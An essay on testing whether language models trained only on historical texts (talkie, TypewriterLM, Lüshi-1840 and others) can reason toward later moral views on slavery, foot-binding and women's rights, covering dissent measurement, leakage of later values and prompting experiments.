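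Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) argues from religious premises. Wollstonecraft holds that God gave human beings reason so that they could become virtuous. If women have reason, their virtue must be of the same kind as men's, and they need an education that develops it. She attributes the faults that men complain of in women to raising girls to please. Most of the book is about education and character, but she also offers what she calls a hint that women ought to have political representatives, and she expects readers to laugh at it.

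John Stuart Mill argued the political case in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He says that men's legal power over women began with superior strength and that nobody ever compared it with an alternative. He argues that nobody can know what women are naturally like, because people have only observed them under that power, and that if women can't do some job, there is no need to forbid them to try. He also notes that Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people are naturally free and others naturally slavish, and that Mill's contemporaries defended husbands' rule in the same way. By 1869 Mill could expect British readers to reject slavery, so he could use as a premise what Cugoano had needed to prove. A model with a later training cutoff likewise has more old conclusions available as premises for new ones.

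The Chinese custom of binding girls' feet to keep them small has a similar history with different premises. In the thirteenth century, the scholar Che Ruoshui wrote that girls not yet four or five years old, who had done nothing wrong, were made to suffer without limit, and that he did not know what use it was. In Li Ruzhen's early nineteenth-century novel *Flowers in the Mirror*, a male merchant travels to a country ruled by women, who bind his feet. The reversal works much like the Golden Rule, by getting men to imagine the practice being done to them. Li's contemporary Yu Zhengxie argued that binding had no basis in antiquity and that weakening women upset the balance of yin and yang.

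All of this predates 1840 and the Christian missionary campaigns. A researcher who searched Chinese texts for the language of rights would miss Yu, because he argued from ancient precedent and cosmology.

### What a cutoff leaves in the texts

For any practice and cutoff date, the texts may already contain the conclusion that the practice is wrong, only the premises for that conclusion, or neither. The premises include facts as well as principles.

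| Practice | Texts and cutoff | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery | English, 1850 | The conclusion |
| Slavery | Printed in Britain's mainland American colonies, 1690 | Premises only, as far as anyone knows |
| Barring women from learning and public office | French, 1700 | The conclusion |
| Denying women the vote | English, 1780 | Premises, and at most stray remarks stating the conclusion |
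| Foot-binding | Chinese, 1840 | The conclusion |
| Foot-binding | Chinese, 1200 | Premises only, as far as anyone knows |
| Releasing CFC refrigerants into the air | English, 1931 | Neither |

Foot-binding in 1200 could test whether a model can derive a moral objection rather than repeat one. Chinese readers already knew the teaching that children owe it to their parents to keep their bodies unharmed, and they could see that binding damaged the feet.

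Texts from 1931 contain principles against harming others but not the fact that makes those principles apply to CFCs, because scientists only worked out in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. If a model trained on texts up to 1931 condemned CFCs for damaging the ozone layer, later knowledge must have leaked into it, so such cases are useful as controls.

The second row of the table depends on the difference between writing and printing. The Germantown petition was written in 1688 as a two-page manuscript, but nobody printed it until an antiquarian found it in 1844. It therefore couldn't be in the training data of a model trained only on print up to 1840. The earliest known antislavery tract printed in those colonies dates from 1693. Bentham's unpublished manuscripts on sexual morality would be missing from a print-only record in the same way.

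Modern editions can also cause dating errors. John-Charles Duffy's 2021 teaching edition of the *Germantown Protest* modernises the spelling and adds an introduction that calls it the first antislavery document in those colonies. A program that dated the whole page to 1688 would include that introduction in the training data as a period text. The Open Anthology of The American Revolution dates Cugoano's book to 1797 in its heading but 1787 in its introduction, so a program that used the heading's date would wrongly exclude the book from a corpus with a 1790 cutoff.

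### Why the arguments usually come first

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah observed that the arguments against duelling, foot-binding and Atlantic slavery were well known long before people gave up these practices. On his account, the main change was that people came to see them as dishonourable. In a *Washington Post* essay the same year, he listed several signs that future generations will condemn a current practice. One is that people have already heard the arguments against it.

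If Appiah is right, the training texts in these experiments will usually contain dissent from the period. Researchers can use later consensus to score a model only on questions where opinion eventually changed, and those are the questions most likely to have a long written case for the change.

Reform came long after these early objections. The United States abolished slavery 177 years after the Germantown petition. Frenchwomen got the vote in 1944, 271 years after Poulain's book, and the new Chinese republic banned foot-binding in 1912, more than 600 years after Che Ruoshui's complaint. A researcher can train a model only on text from before the first known critic, but much less text survives from those centuries, and a model needs a great deal of it to learn to write coherently.

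Appiah's cases are few, and he chose practices that ended, so they don't show that an argument in print usually wins. Plenty of dissenting views lost. People may also have dropped some practices without much argument because a new technology made them pointless. Those cases would avoid the confound, but they would give the researcher no moral verdict to score a model's answers against.

### Measuring the dissent in a corpus

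Even when dissent exists in the historical record, a researcher still has to estimate how much of it was in a model's training data. The simplest way is to count keywords such as "abolition" or "man-stealing", but defenders of slavery used those words too, and critics didn't always use the expected ones. The Germantown petitioners, for example, wrote about slaves but never used the word "slavery". A search for "slave trade" would also miss their objection to "the traffick of men Body", which the transcription *Germantown Friends' Protest Against Slavery, 1688* gives in its original spelling.

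Stance classification does better. Historians read a sample of passages and label each one as condemning the practice, defending it or only mentioning it. A program learns from those labels and sorts the rest of the corpus. It will make mistakes, and when dissent is rare the false alarms can outnumber the real finds. The historians can estimate both error rates by checking the program against labelled passages it has not seen, and then correct the total:

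true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the program flags 3% of passages as condemning slavery, catches 80% of the real condemnations, and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The true share is then (3 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or about 1.3%, and roughly two thirds of the flagged passages are false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is really 2.5%, the estimate drops to about 0.6%. Because a half-point error in the false-alarm rate roughly halves the estimate, a large labelled sample matters more than a slightly better program.

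The researcher also has to decide which texts to include when calculating the share of dissent. Suppose that of every 100 texts that touch on slavery, 92 accept it without comment, three defend it and five condemn it. Dissent makes up 5% of the texts that touch on slavery but 62.5% of those that argue about it. The second figure is more useful for predicting what a retrieving model will say when asked whether slavery is wrong. Reprints complicate both figures, because a pamphlet that appears forty times in the training data influences the model more than one that appears once.

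A third method, word embeddings, captures how words are used across a whole set of texts rather than in individual passages. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) explains how it works. A program gives every word a random list of numbers, called a vector, and then adjusts the vectors until they are good at predicting a word from its neighbours. Words that appear near similar words, such as "fork" and "knife", get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers can train separate embeddings on each decade's texts and compare a word's position over time.

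Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, applied this to "slavery". They used embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999, which other researchers had trained on about 850 billion words and symbols from Google Books. From a published dictionary of moral vocabulary they took a set of virtue words and a set of vice words, and averaged the vectors in each set to get two reference points. The closer a word lies to one of these points, the higher the probability the method gives that category:

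probability of a category ∝ exp(−distance from the word to that category's average)

As a made-up example, if "slavery" were 1.0 from the virtue point and 1.2 from the vice point, the formula would give virtue a probability of 55%. If the distances were swapped, the probability would be 45%.

In their results, "slavery" starts the nineteenth century near the border between virtue and vice and moves toward the centre of vice over the next two hundred years. It seems to drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. On text from the 1990s, the method sorted the dictionary's own moral words into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Its scores for about 12,000 words had a modest correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are.

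This is good evidence that the language around slavery changed, but a position near the border in 1800 does not mean that half of all writers approved of slavery. A word can be there because people used it in many neutral contexts, or because writers also used "slavery" to complain about subjection to a king or dependence on drink. A minister who denied that slavery was a sin also put "slavery" next to "sin", just as an abolitionist did. An embedding can therefore move toward vice because people have started arguing about a practice, before many of them have changed their minds.

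Newer work improves the method but doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues start from surveys in which people say what a word brings to mind, such as "unhealthy" for "smoking". They train a program to predict those associations from text, then run it on American texts from the 1850s to the 2000s. The program's scores for moral polarity, meaning how positive or negative a word's moral associations are, correlate at about 0.67 with scores from the surveys. The researchers also try to distinguish words that have moral associations of their own from words that only appear near moral words, as "cigarettes" might appear near "law".

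However, the surveys date from 2011 to 2018, so the program learned what counts as moral from modern respondents, and the only direct check against people's associations is also modern. The texts also begin too late to cover most of the argument over slavery. Leach and colleagues cover the 1830s to the 1990s and found that words for people, animals and the environment became more strongly associated with words of concern. They measured a broad change in language, and "slave" was not among the 84 words they tracked. None of these three studies estimates what share of passages condemned slavery, which a researcher studying the confound most needs to know.

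### Why print is a poor guide to opinion

Even an exact count of printed condemnations would not show how many people opposed slavery, because enslaved people, who had the strongest reasons to object, had the least chance to publish. Cugoano learned to read and write only after he reached England. He recalls that the captives on the ship from Africa planned to burn it and die together, but someone betrayed them. Most resistance of that kind left no text by the people who took part.

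The share of published writing that opposes slavery can differ widely from the share of people who oppose it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a fifth of a colony's people are slaves, all of whom object to slavery, and 5% of the free people also object. Then 24% of the population objects. If only free people publish, and each critic writes four times as much about slavery as each supporter, dissent makes up 17% of what they print on the subject. If critics and supporters wrote equal amounts, it would make up 5%, even though everyone's opinions were the same as before.

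Free critics also had reasons to keep quiet. Lay's 1737 book includes an address that the Quaker William Burling wrote in 1718. Burling complains that nobody can condemn slavery as it deserves without also condemning many fellow Quakers, including elders. Lay writes that slaveholders attacked the character of another critic, Ralph Sandiford, because they could not disprove a word of his book. But a determined critic with some money could get into print even if few people agreed with him. According to its title page, Lay's book was printed "for the AUTHOR".

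Whether a model could be repeating dissent depends on what was printed. How many people held a view matters for a different claim, that the model has gone beyond the moral views of its time. If 24% of a colony's people rejected slavery, a model that rejects it has at most gone beyond the views of the colony's free majority.

The two sides also present each other's views. Aristotle records his opponents' case to answer it, and Cugoano prints a defender's claim that nature made Africans fit only for slavery. Two years after his book on equality, Poulain published *On the Excellence of Men*, which sets out the case for male superiority so that readers can see how weak it is. Lay writes more than a page in the voice of the slaveholders, who vow to condemn Sandiford in his grave and carry on as before. A program that classified that page without its context could easily count it as a defence of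 slavery.

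## What existing period-trained models say about contested practices

Testing whether a model can go beyond the moral views of its era requires a question on which most of its training texts disagree with later consensus. Slavery is not such a question for most existing period-trained models.

The table lists the main models. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes the only Chinese one. The figures for Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich, come from the news aggregator daily.dev. The rest come from *A Language Model from 1913* and Levine and colleagues. A token is a word or part of a word.

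| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 12,262 Chinese books, 1.28 billion characters | 1840 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | London texts from 1800 onward | 1875 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | British texts from 1837 onward | 1899 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | English texts | 1900 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
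| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 onward, nearly all from Harvard's library | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | 1930 |

Parliament ended slavery in most of the British Empire in the 1830s, and the United States ended it in 1865. Every English model in the table has a cutoff of 1875 or later, by which time most British and American writers probably treated slavery as a wrong their countries had corrected. A retrieving model and an extrapolating model would both condemn slavery almost every time, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and a condemnation would do little to show which kind of model gave it.

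The cutoff dates make the training texts seem newer than they are. As Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) notes, 1930 is only the latest date among talkie's texts. Most of TypewriterLM's texts date from 1800 to 1900, and some of them probably defend slavery. A researcher could draw out such a defence with the right prompt, but the result would reflect the prompt more than the model's ability to reason.

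Liu mentions a 2026 project by Elisabeth Fittschen and colleagues that trained small models on English text from five separate periods to study how the language changed. The same approach could produce a model trained only on text from before abolition, though the model would have to be large enough to follow an argument.

### Which practices are still worth asking about

The dates when laws changed are only a rough guide to which practices most texts still accepted at each cutoff, so researchers need to count the texts.

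| Cutoff | Practice that was still widely accepted | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1840, Chinese | Binding girls' feet | Banned in 1912 |
| 1840, Chinese | Slavery | Abolished in 1910 |
| 1875, British | A husband's control of his wife's property | Ended in 1882 |
| 1875 to 1900, British | Denying women the vote | Ended in stages, 1918 and 1928 |
| 1900 to 1930, British | Imprisoning men for homosexual acts | Ended in England in 1967 |
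| 1913 to 1930, American | Racial segregation in public places | Outlawed in 1964 |
| 1930, American | State bans on interracial marriage | Struck down in 1967 |
| 1930, British | Dismissing women from the civil service when they married | Ended in 1946 |

The table no longer includes women's suffrage by 1930 because Britain and the United States had both granted it. It is already a doubtful choice for 1913, when newspapers covered the campaign for it heavily and the texts may have been evenly divided.

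A model that condemned any practice in this table would be disagreeing with most of the texts. It could still be repeating a critic, because all of these practices had critics in print before the cutoff. For Lüshi-1840, that critic could be Yu Zhengxie, who had argued against foot-binding by then. Liu plans to release the list of books, so a researcher could check whether it includes Yu's essay. Liu's tests of the model measure its knowledge of events and names, not its moral views.

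### Twelve moral questions for talkie

Yakura and colleagues collected talkie's answers to moral questions for *Time Machine Experiments*. They started with about 420 questions, mostly from early Gallup polls, and another 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. They removed questions that depended on later events, asked for a fact or a prediction, or would confuse a reader in either 1930 or the present. That left 41, from which they chose 12, including questions on married women's paid work, contraception, capital punishment, interracial marriage and same-sex relations.

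They then turned each question into an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. In 1969 Gallup had asked whether it was wrong for a man and a woman to have relations before marriage. The word "wrong" would have given talkie a verdict to repeat, so the prompt became "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is". Talkie continued "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as a sentence about childbirth, so the team had to add "deliberately".

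The team prompted talkie twice for each answer. The first prompt asked for a one-word judgment to complete the sentence. The second included that judgment and asked for a reason of at most twelve words, following "The reason is that". An earlier version of the second prompt ended in "because", and talkie tended to repeat its judgment instead of giving a reason.

In the reference answers, talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It called both the death penalty for murder and striking a misbehaving child "justifiable". On 10 of the 12 items, its answer was opposed to that of GPT-5.5, the present-day model the team used for comparison.

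This procedure is a sensible way to collect verdicts, but it can't show that talkie reached them by reasoning, because the second prompt already contains the verdict when talkie writes the reason. If the first draw had been "admirable", the second prompt would have asked why interracial marriage is admirable, and talkie might well have supplied a reason. A test of reasoning would have to get the considerations before the verdict, or change one of them and see whether the verdict changes.

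The study measured the reactions of 240 human participants. Talking with talkie weakened participants' belief that people a century ago valued morality more than people do today, by 0.79 points more on a seven-point scale than talking with GPT-5.5 did.

Participants' free conversations with talkie are more direct evidence about reasoning. Participants often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but made judgments about particular groups that were inconsistent with it. Retrieval would easily explain this, since the principle and the unequal judgments were both common in print and a model can reproduce each in its usual context. But many people in 1930 also held both views, and a model that samples its words can express different views in different answers. The inconsistency suggests that talkie had not applied the principle to those groups, but doesn't show that it couldn't.

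Ranke-4B can mix hostile and reformist voices in a single paragraph, as it does in replies on women's work and on homosexuality included in the project's notes. A researcher who scored such a paragraph as simply for or against would record only the voice that took up more space. It would be better to score each claim separately.

### Why the commonest answer hides dissent

Yakura and colleagues sampled talkie's answer to each item 25 times, and generated one more answer by always choosing the most likely next word. They read the samples and picked one reference answer per item, which had to be coherent, substantive, and not circular. Among the answers that met these criteria, they preferred one that agreed with most of the samples and used words that a modern participant could understand and might guess.

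The study used a single reference answer because participants were scored on how well they predicted it. Anyone studying dissent needs the individual samples, which this procedure discards. A model that approves of a practice in 13 of 25 samples would get the same kind of reference answer as one that approves in all 25, although the first condemns the practice nearly half the time. Chance can also determine which side the reference answer takes. If a model approves 52% of the time, there is about a 42% chance that most of 25 samples will condemn the practice.

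Rare dissent may not appear at all. The chance of missing a verdict that the model gives with probability *p* in *n* independent samples is:

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model gives a verdict 4% of the time, a researcher who draws 25 samples has a 36% chance of never seeing it. The researcher needs 74 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The team flagged two items, euthanasia and the physical discipline of children, on which talkie's samples were split. The reference answer for striking a child is "justifiable", but some samples took the other side, so readers who see only the reference answer will get a misleading picture of the model.

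Reporting the number of samples on each side would solve most of this problem with little extra work, and would also allow a comparison with the training texts. If 40% of samples condemn a practice, and so do about 40% of the training passages that argue about it, retrieval is enough to explain the answers. If 80% of samples condemn it instead, the difference needs another explanation, though that could be leakage or the wording of the prompt.

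The team also compared talkie's most frequent position on each issue with old poll results. They matched on five of the eight Gallup items, or five of seven excluding abortion, where the 1962 poll had asked about specific cases. Coin flips would match at least five of eight 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie reflects the period. The polls were also taken years or decades after talkie's cutoff, so some of the disagreements may only reflect later changes in opinion.

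### What an experiment has to establish

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments with period-trained models, and moral tests need all of them.

Grounding a model historically means documenting its training texts and stating clearly whom they represent. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) criticize talkie on this point in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. According to Digital Humanities Now, they argue that white, male and elite voices dominate its training texts, which came from easily available digital repositories, and that the project presents bigoted output as historical truth. In a passage reproduced in Active History's *Tag Archives*, they also object that the announcement claims predictive ability without the evidence others would need to reproduce the experiment.

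The charge about historical truth seems too strong, since Levine and colleagues say only that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts. The criticism of the texts is harder to answer. If the repositories hold few writings by black authors, they also hold little of those authors' criticism of segregation, so a model may fail to condemn segregation because of what libraries chose to scan.

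Polay and her coauthors also object that the team released talkie without guardrails, the additional training that discourages offensive output. The complaint is reasonable for a public chatbot, but guardrails would invalidate a moral experiment because they would teach a model of 1930 the approved answers of 2026 on exactly the questions a researcher wants to ask.

Interaction specification means recording how the researchers chose the prompts and answers, and what they fixed before collecting data. Yakura and colleagues warn that without this record, those choices can create the contrast between past and present that the researchers then report as a finding.

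GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, style and training as well as in cutoff date, so differences between their answers may not be due to the date alone. In 94 of 300 early samples, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a position, so Yakura and colleagues had to restrict it to two possible sides. They acknowledge that no available model differs from talkie only in its cutoff date.

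The closest comparison is talkie's modern twin, which Levine and colleagues built with the same architecture and amount of computation but trained on recent web pages. The twin did better on standard tests, although removing questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. If both got the same idealizing prompt and only the twin condemned segregation, the difference in training texts would explain this much better than a difference in size. Yakura and colleagues recommend using the twin in follow-ups to their experiment.

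A researcher could also ask each of Ranke-4B's five versions, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, about the same practice and see whether later versions condemn it more often. If condemnations rose steadily alongside dissent in the training texts, that would suggest retrieval. If a version condemned the practice well before condemnations appeared in the training texts, that could be a sign of moral reasoning.

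Temporal integrity, the remaining requirement, means that the cutoff applies to everything that shapes the model's answers, including later training and prompts. Asking the model when its knowledge ends can't establish this.

### How later values get past a cutoff

Most leakage starts with a dating error. A modern introduction to the Germantown petition, for instance, could enter the training data as a text from 1688. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition.

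Periodicals cause a similar error. The filter for TypewriterLM used one date per source, which for a long-running series could be the year it began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so its later volumes passed the 1913 cutoff. As a result, an early version of TypewriterLM could explain that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation. The developers traced the answer to a likely source in the journal, which credits Martin Luther King and those who joined him with bringing about the act. Having this text in the training data would have invalidated any test of whether a model of 1913 could work out that segregation was wrong.

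Talkie's leaks include Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet when The Decoder asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered that it was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A model can evidently give a convincing period answer even when it has later information on the subject, so an experimenter who takes a few such answers as evidence that the cutoff has held could be badly wrong.

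Chinese texts are harder to date because the open collections give a dynasty at best. Liu's first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus effectively ended in 1644 but also contained twentieth-century material.

After rebuilding the corpus, Liu searched it for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not checked for. The search found prefaces from the 1840s, a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840. These four books make up only 0.05% of the corpus, but at about 640,000 characters they are easily long enough to contain a complete argument against foot-binding.

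### What leakage tests can detect

The developers of TypewriterLM checked its cutoff by measuring how well it predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They calculated a score called bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) ÷ length in bytes

A description's surprise score is higher when the model gives it a lower probability, so a working cutoff should raise the scores for later events. TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 bits per byte before its cutoff to 1.60 after it, where a byte is roughly one letter. For a description of 60 letters, that difference makes the text millions of times less probable. A modern model's scores stayed fairly flat across the same centuries, so the later descriptions were not simply harder to predict.

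This is good evidence that TypewriterLM lacks most knowledge of the later twentieth century, but much weaker evidence that its training data contains no leaked moral arguments. A sentence claiming that separate schools are unjust contains no name, date or invention that would be out of place in 1913, so the test would not detect it. The score is also an average over many events, so one leaked volume would barely change it.

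A second test asked the models to explain events and give the year. A strict score required the correct year plus some correct information not already in the question, while a relaxed score did not require the year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict / relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, larger question-answering version | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
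| talkie, question-answering version | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's failure on everything after 1875 doesn't show that its training data was free of later text, because it also failed on almost everything before 1875. TypewriterLM's low figures need similar caution. If it can date and explain only 6 in 100 events from its own period, it would probably also fail on most later events that leaked in on a single page. The developers say that later social values could have leaked in undetected, because finding them requires prompting the model for specific answers and judging those answers.

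Liu's results give a rough idea of how much later text must leak into a corpus before such tests detect it. Liu trained two smaller models, one on the 1840 corpus and one on the same corpus plus 34.3 million characters of later text, more than half of it court records. With a modern model as the baseline, events after 1840 were about 33% more surprising than events before 1820 to the first model, but only 16% more surprising to the second. The test clearly detected the added text, but that text was over 50 times larger than the four late books, and the court records described the kinds of events being tested. None of Liu's tests revealed the later material that the search of the corpus had found.

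Searching the training texts is safer for a moral experiment than relying on the model's ignorance of later events. A researcher can assign each text its latest plausible date, drop texts whose dates are doubtful, and read every passage that condemns the practice being tested. Reading them all can be manageable even for a very large corpus, since there may be few such passages.

### A modern judge in the training

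A base model trained only on correctly dated texts can still acquire modern values in post-training. Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old books with a regular structure. They then had talkie answer a range of requests and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to judge the answers. They trained talkie to favour the answers it rated better. A final round used conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

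The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, and talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Nobody asked the judge to reward modern morals. But if it rated tolerant-sounding answers even slightly higher, training would have made them more common, and searching talkie's historical texts would not reveal the cause. Levine and colleagues accept that this kind of training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After such training, a smaller version wrote in the numbered lists of modern web articles.

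TypewriterLM's developers tried to prevent this by requiring every word of a training answer to come from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". GPT-1900, which its maker tested on later discoveries in physics, instead learned from answers that a modern model wrote freely. TypewriterLM's restriction is an improvement, but a modern model still helped select the examples, and selection can favor a moral outlook without adding any new words.

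It is unclear how much of this affects the answers Yakura and colleagues collected. In one appendix they write that their historical model had no instruction tuning (training to follow requests), but in another they call their deployed system instruction-tuned. They may have taken the reference answers from the base model and used the instruction-tuned version for conversation. The base model is the safer choice for moral tests, even if it is harder to question.

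### Why a modern model can't play the part

An alternative to training a model on period texts is to have a strong present-day model answer as someone from 1850. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested two versions of this idea. Giving a modern model examples of period prose did not produce writing consistent with the period's style. Further training on old texts produced better imitations, which fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from authentic writing. The paper tentatively concluded that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require training on period texts from the start.

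Style is easier to fake than moral reasoning, so a modern model could write flawless Victorian prose and still condemn slavery for modern reasons. Yakura and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xin Gao and colleagues, which found that telling a model to ignore later knowledge works especially badly when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. This is usually the case with moral questions. A model can avoid mentioning the Civil War and still give a verdict that depends on how people wrote about slavery after it.

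*ProgressGym*, a 2024 project on moral progress, produced 18 historical models, in two sizes for each of nine centuries. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3, a modern model, trained further on texts from a single century. The models for the 1200s therefore started with the moral opinions of the modern internet. Further training can make those opinions less likely to appear, but it may not remove them.

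In one of the project's tasks, an algorithm receives information about human preferences in successive centuries and has to predict the preferences of a later century, which are withheld. A simple method is to extend the trend. As an invented example, if support for a practice fell from 0.7 in one century to 0.5 in the next, this method would predict 0.3 for the century after.

This experiment is a reasonable way to compare methods for keeping AI systems up to date with changing values. It can't show that a model would have reached a later moral view from earlier texts, because Llama 3 contained the later view before the experiment started.

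### The capability floor

A model's moral failures are informative only if the model is also good enough at ordinary reasoning. The figures below, from *A Language Model from 1913*, are for two multiple-choice tests on which random guessing would score about 25%. One test uses difficult school science questions, and the other involves choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Qwen3-4B is a small modern model included for comparison.

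| Model | School science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The three smallest models did no better than guessing on the science questions. The tests' modern English is part of the problem. When the developers rewrote 2,048 of the everyday scenes in older prose, TypewriterLM improved from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Talkie scored 52% on the rewritten scenes, almost matching Qwen3-4B. So the original scores understate what the historical models can do, but the weakest are still not competent reasoners when tested in older prose.

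Talkie's programming results show a similar limit. Given example programs, it solved some problems in Python, a language invented long after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues report that every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Deriving an unfamiliar moral conclusion takes more steps than that. Suppose an argument has four steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the argument only 13% of the time, compared with 66% if it gets each step right 90% of the time. A model well below the floor will hardly ever reach the conclusion, whether or not the premises in its texts support it, so we can't tell from its failure whether moral reasoning from those texts is possible.

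A researcher can check for this by giving the model a similar problem without moral controversy. For example, the researcher might tell the model that only people who signed a lease owe rent under it and that a tenant's son never signed, then ask whether the son owes anything. If the model can't answer that reliably, there is no point asking it whether children should inherit their parents' slavery.

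Larger models should help. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. But their texts run to the end of 1930. A model trained only on English texts from before abolition would lack everything printed in the following century, when far more was published, so it would probably be worse at following the arguments in the test.

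## Prompting experiments that compare winning and losing dissent

A researcher can look for moral reasoning in a period-trained model without training anything new. In the simplest experiment, the researcher first asks a plain moral question, such as whether women should be allowed to vote, and records how often the model's answers agree with later consensus. The researcher then repeats the question with an idealizing prompt, which calls for full information, impartiality and careful thought. If agreement rises from 30% to 55%, the prompt has moved the model 25 points toward later consensus.

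As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment on a period-trained model. Yakura and colleagues came closest when they asked talkie twelve questions, but they used only plain wording. *ProgressGym*'s prediction task is a different exercise and used modern models. Most of the evidence about what could go wrong with the experiment also comes from modern models.

### The reformers' own words

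Idealizing prompts use words such as "impartial", "enlightened" and "humane". Reformers around 1900 used the same words of themselves and their causes. A model that reads "An enlightened and impartial person would say that" may therefore continue in the style of a reform pamphlet, and endorse votes for women because reform pamphlets did. Similarly, a period phrase led the Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* to produce the newspaper columns that went with it.

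Yudkowsky's wording for idealized wishes has the same problem. Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment* quotes a fuller version, which adds that we should have "grown up farther together", counts only the wishes on which people converge, and mentions being more the people we wished we were. Many educated Americans in 1913 wished for a healthier and more intelligent population, and eugenicists, who wanted to control who had children, promised them one. A prompt based on this wording could easily lead a model of 1913 to the eugenics literature.

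A base model may not follow an instruction. When Yakura and colleagues told talkie to avoid circular reasoning, its answers repeated words from the instruction, but the reasoning stayed circular. A base model told to be impartial might similarly use the word "impartial" and change nothing else. Someone scoring the answers could mistake that for impartial thought.

One way around this is to write the prompt as the opening of a document, such as "After ten years' study of the question, in which he heard every party to it, the judge wrote that to deny women the vote is". Another is to use a post-trained version of the model, although post-training can damage its grasp of period text. *A Language Model from 1913* shows that the damage varies. One question-answering version of TypewriterLM predicted descriptions of events before its cutoff as well as the base model did, at 1.23 bits per byte against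 1.24, where lower is better. Another question-answering version scored 1.96. Talkie's score rose from 1.14 to 1.32 after post-training. These scores are a reason to prefer the first TypewriterLM version to the second, though they don't measure moral outlook.

### How framing moves present-day models

Present-day models can argue either side of a moral question on request. In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024), Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues asked eight models, all now old, to explain why 2,140 social media comments were sexist, and also why they were not. Human annotators had labelled the comments as sexist in indirect ways. Human raters read a sample of the models' answers and found at least 89% of every model's defences of the comments very comprehensible. Another model, Claude 2, refused to write the defences, so the team left it out.

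Guo and colleagues also found that it was easier to explain why a comment was sexist than why it wasn't, even for comments that nobody had labelled as sexist. If condemnation is generally easier to write than approval, a prompt that asks for careful argument could make a model condemn more practices of every kind. Later generations would also have rejected some of these practices, so the prompt would appear to have improved the model's judgment.

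Irrelevant text can also change a model's choices. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had models decide whether a character called Alex should return all, half or none of €30 credited to him by mistake. Before deciding, the models read about something good, neutral or bad that Alex had done, unrelated to the money. Across 1,080 combinations of past deeds and present decisions, the good and bad histories systematically changed the models' choices.

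An idealizing prompt usually describes an admirable person, and that description could produce the same effect without any reflection. The researcher therefore needs a comparison prompt that is about as long and as flattering but doesn't mention reflection. For the judge, it might be: "After ten years' service on the northern circuit, in which he never missed a sitting, the judge wrote that to deny women the vote is".

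Some changes in wording matter much less. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, cite a 2026 study in which Liu and colleagues (not the Liu who built Lüshi-1840) asked models to estimate how people in various countries would answer survey questions. The estimates correlated above 0.96 across prompt wordings. But that is a factual question about public opinion, and there is less reason to expect such stability when a model has to give its own verdict.

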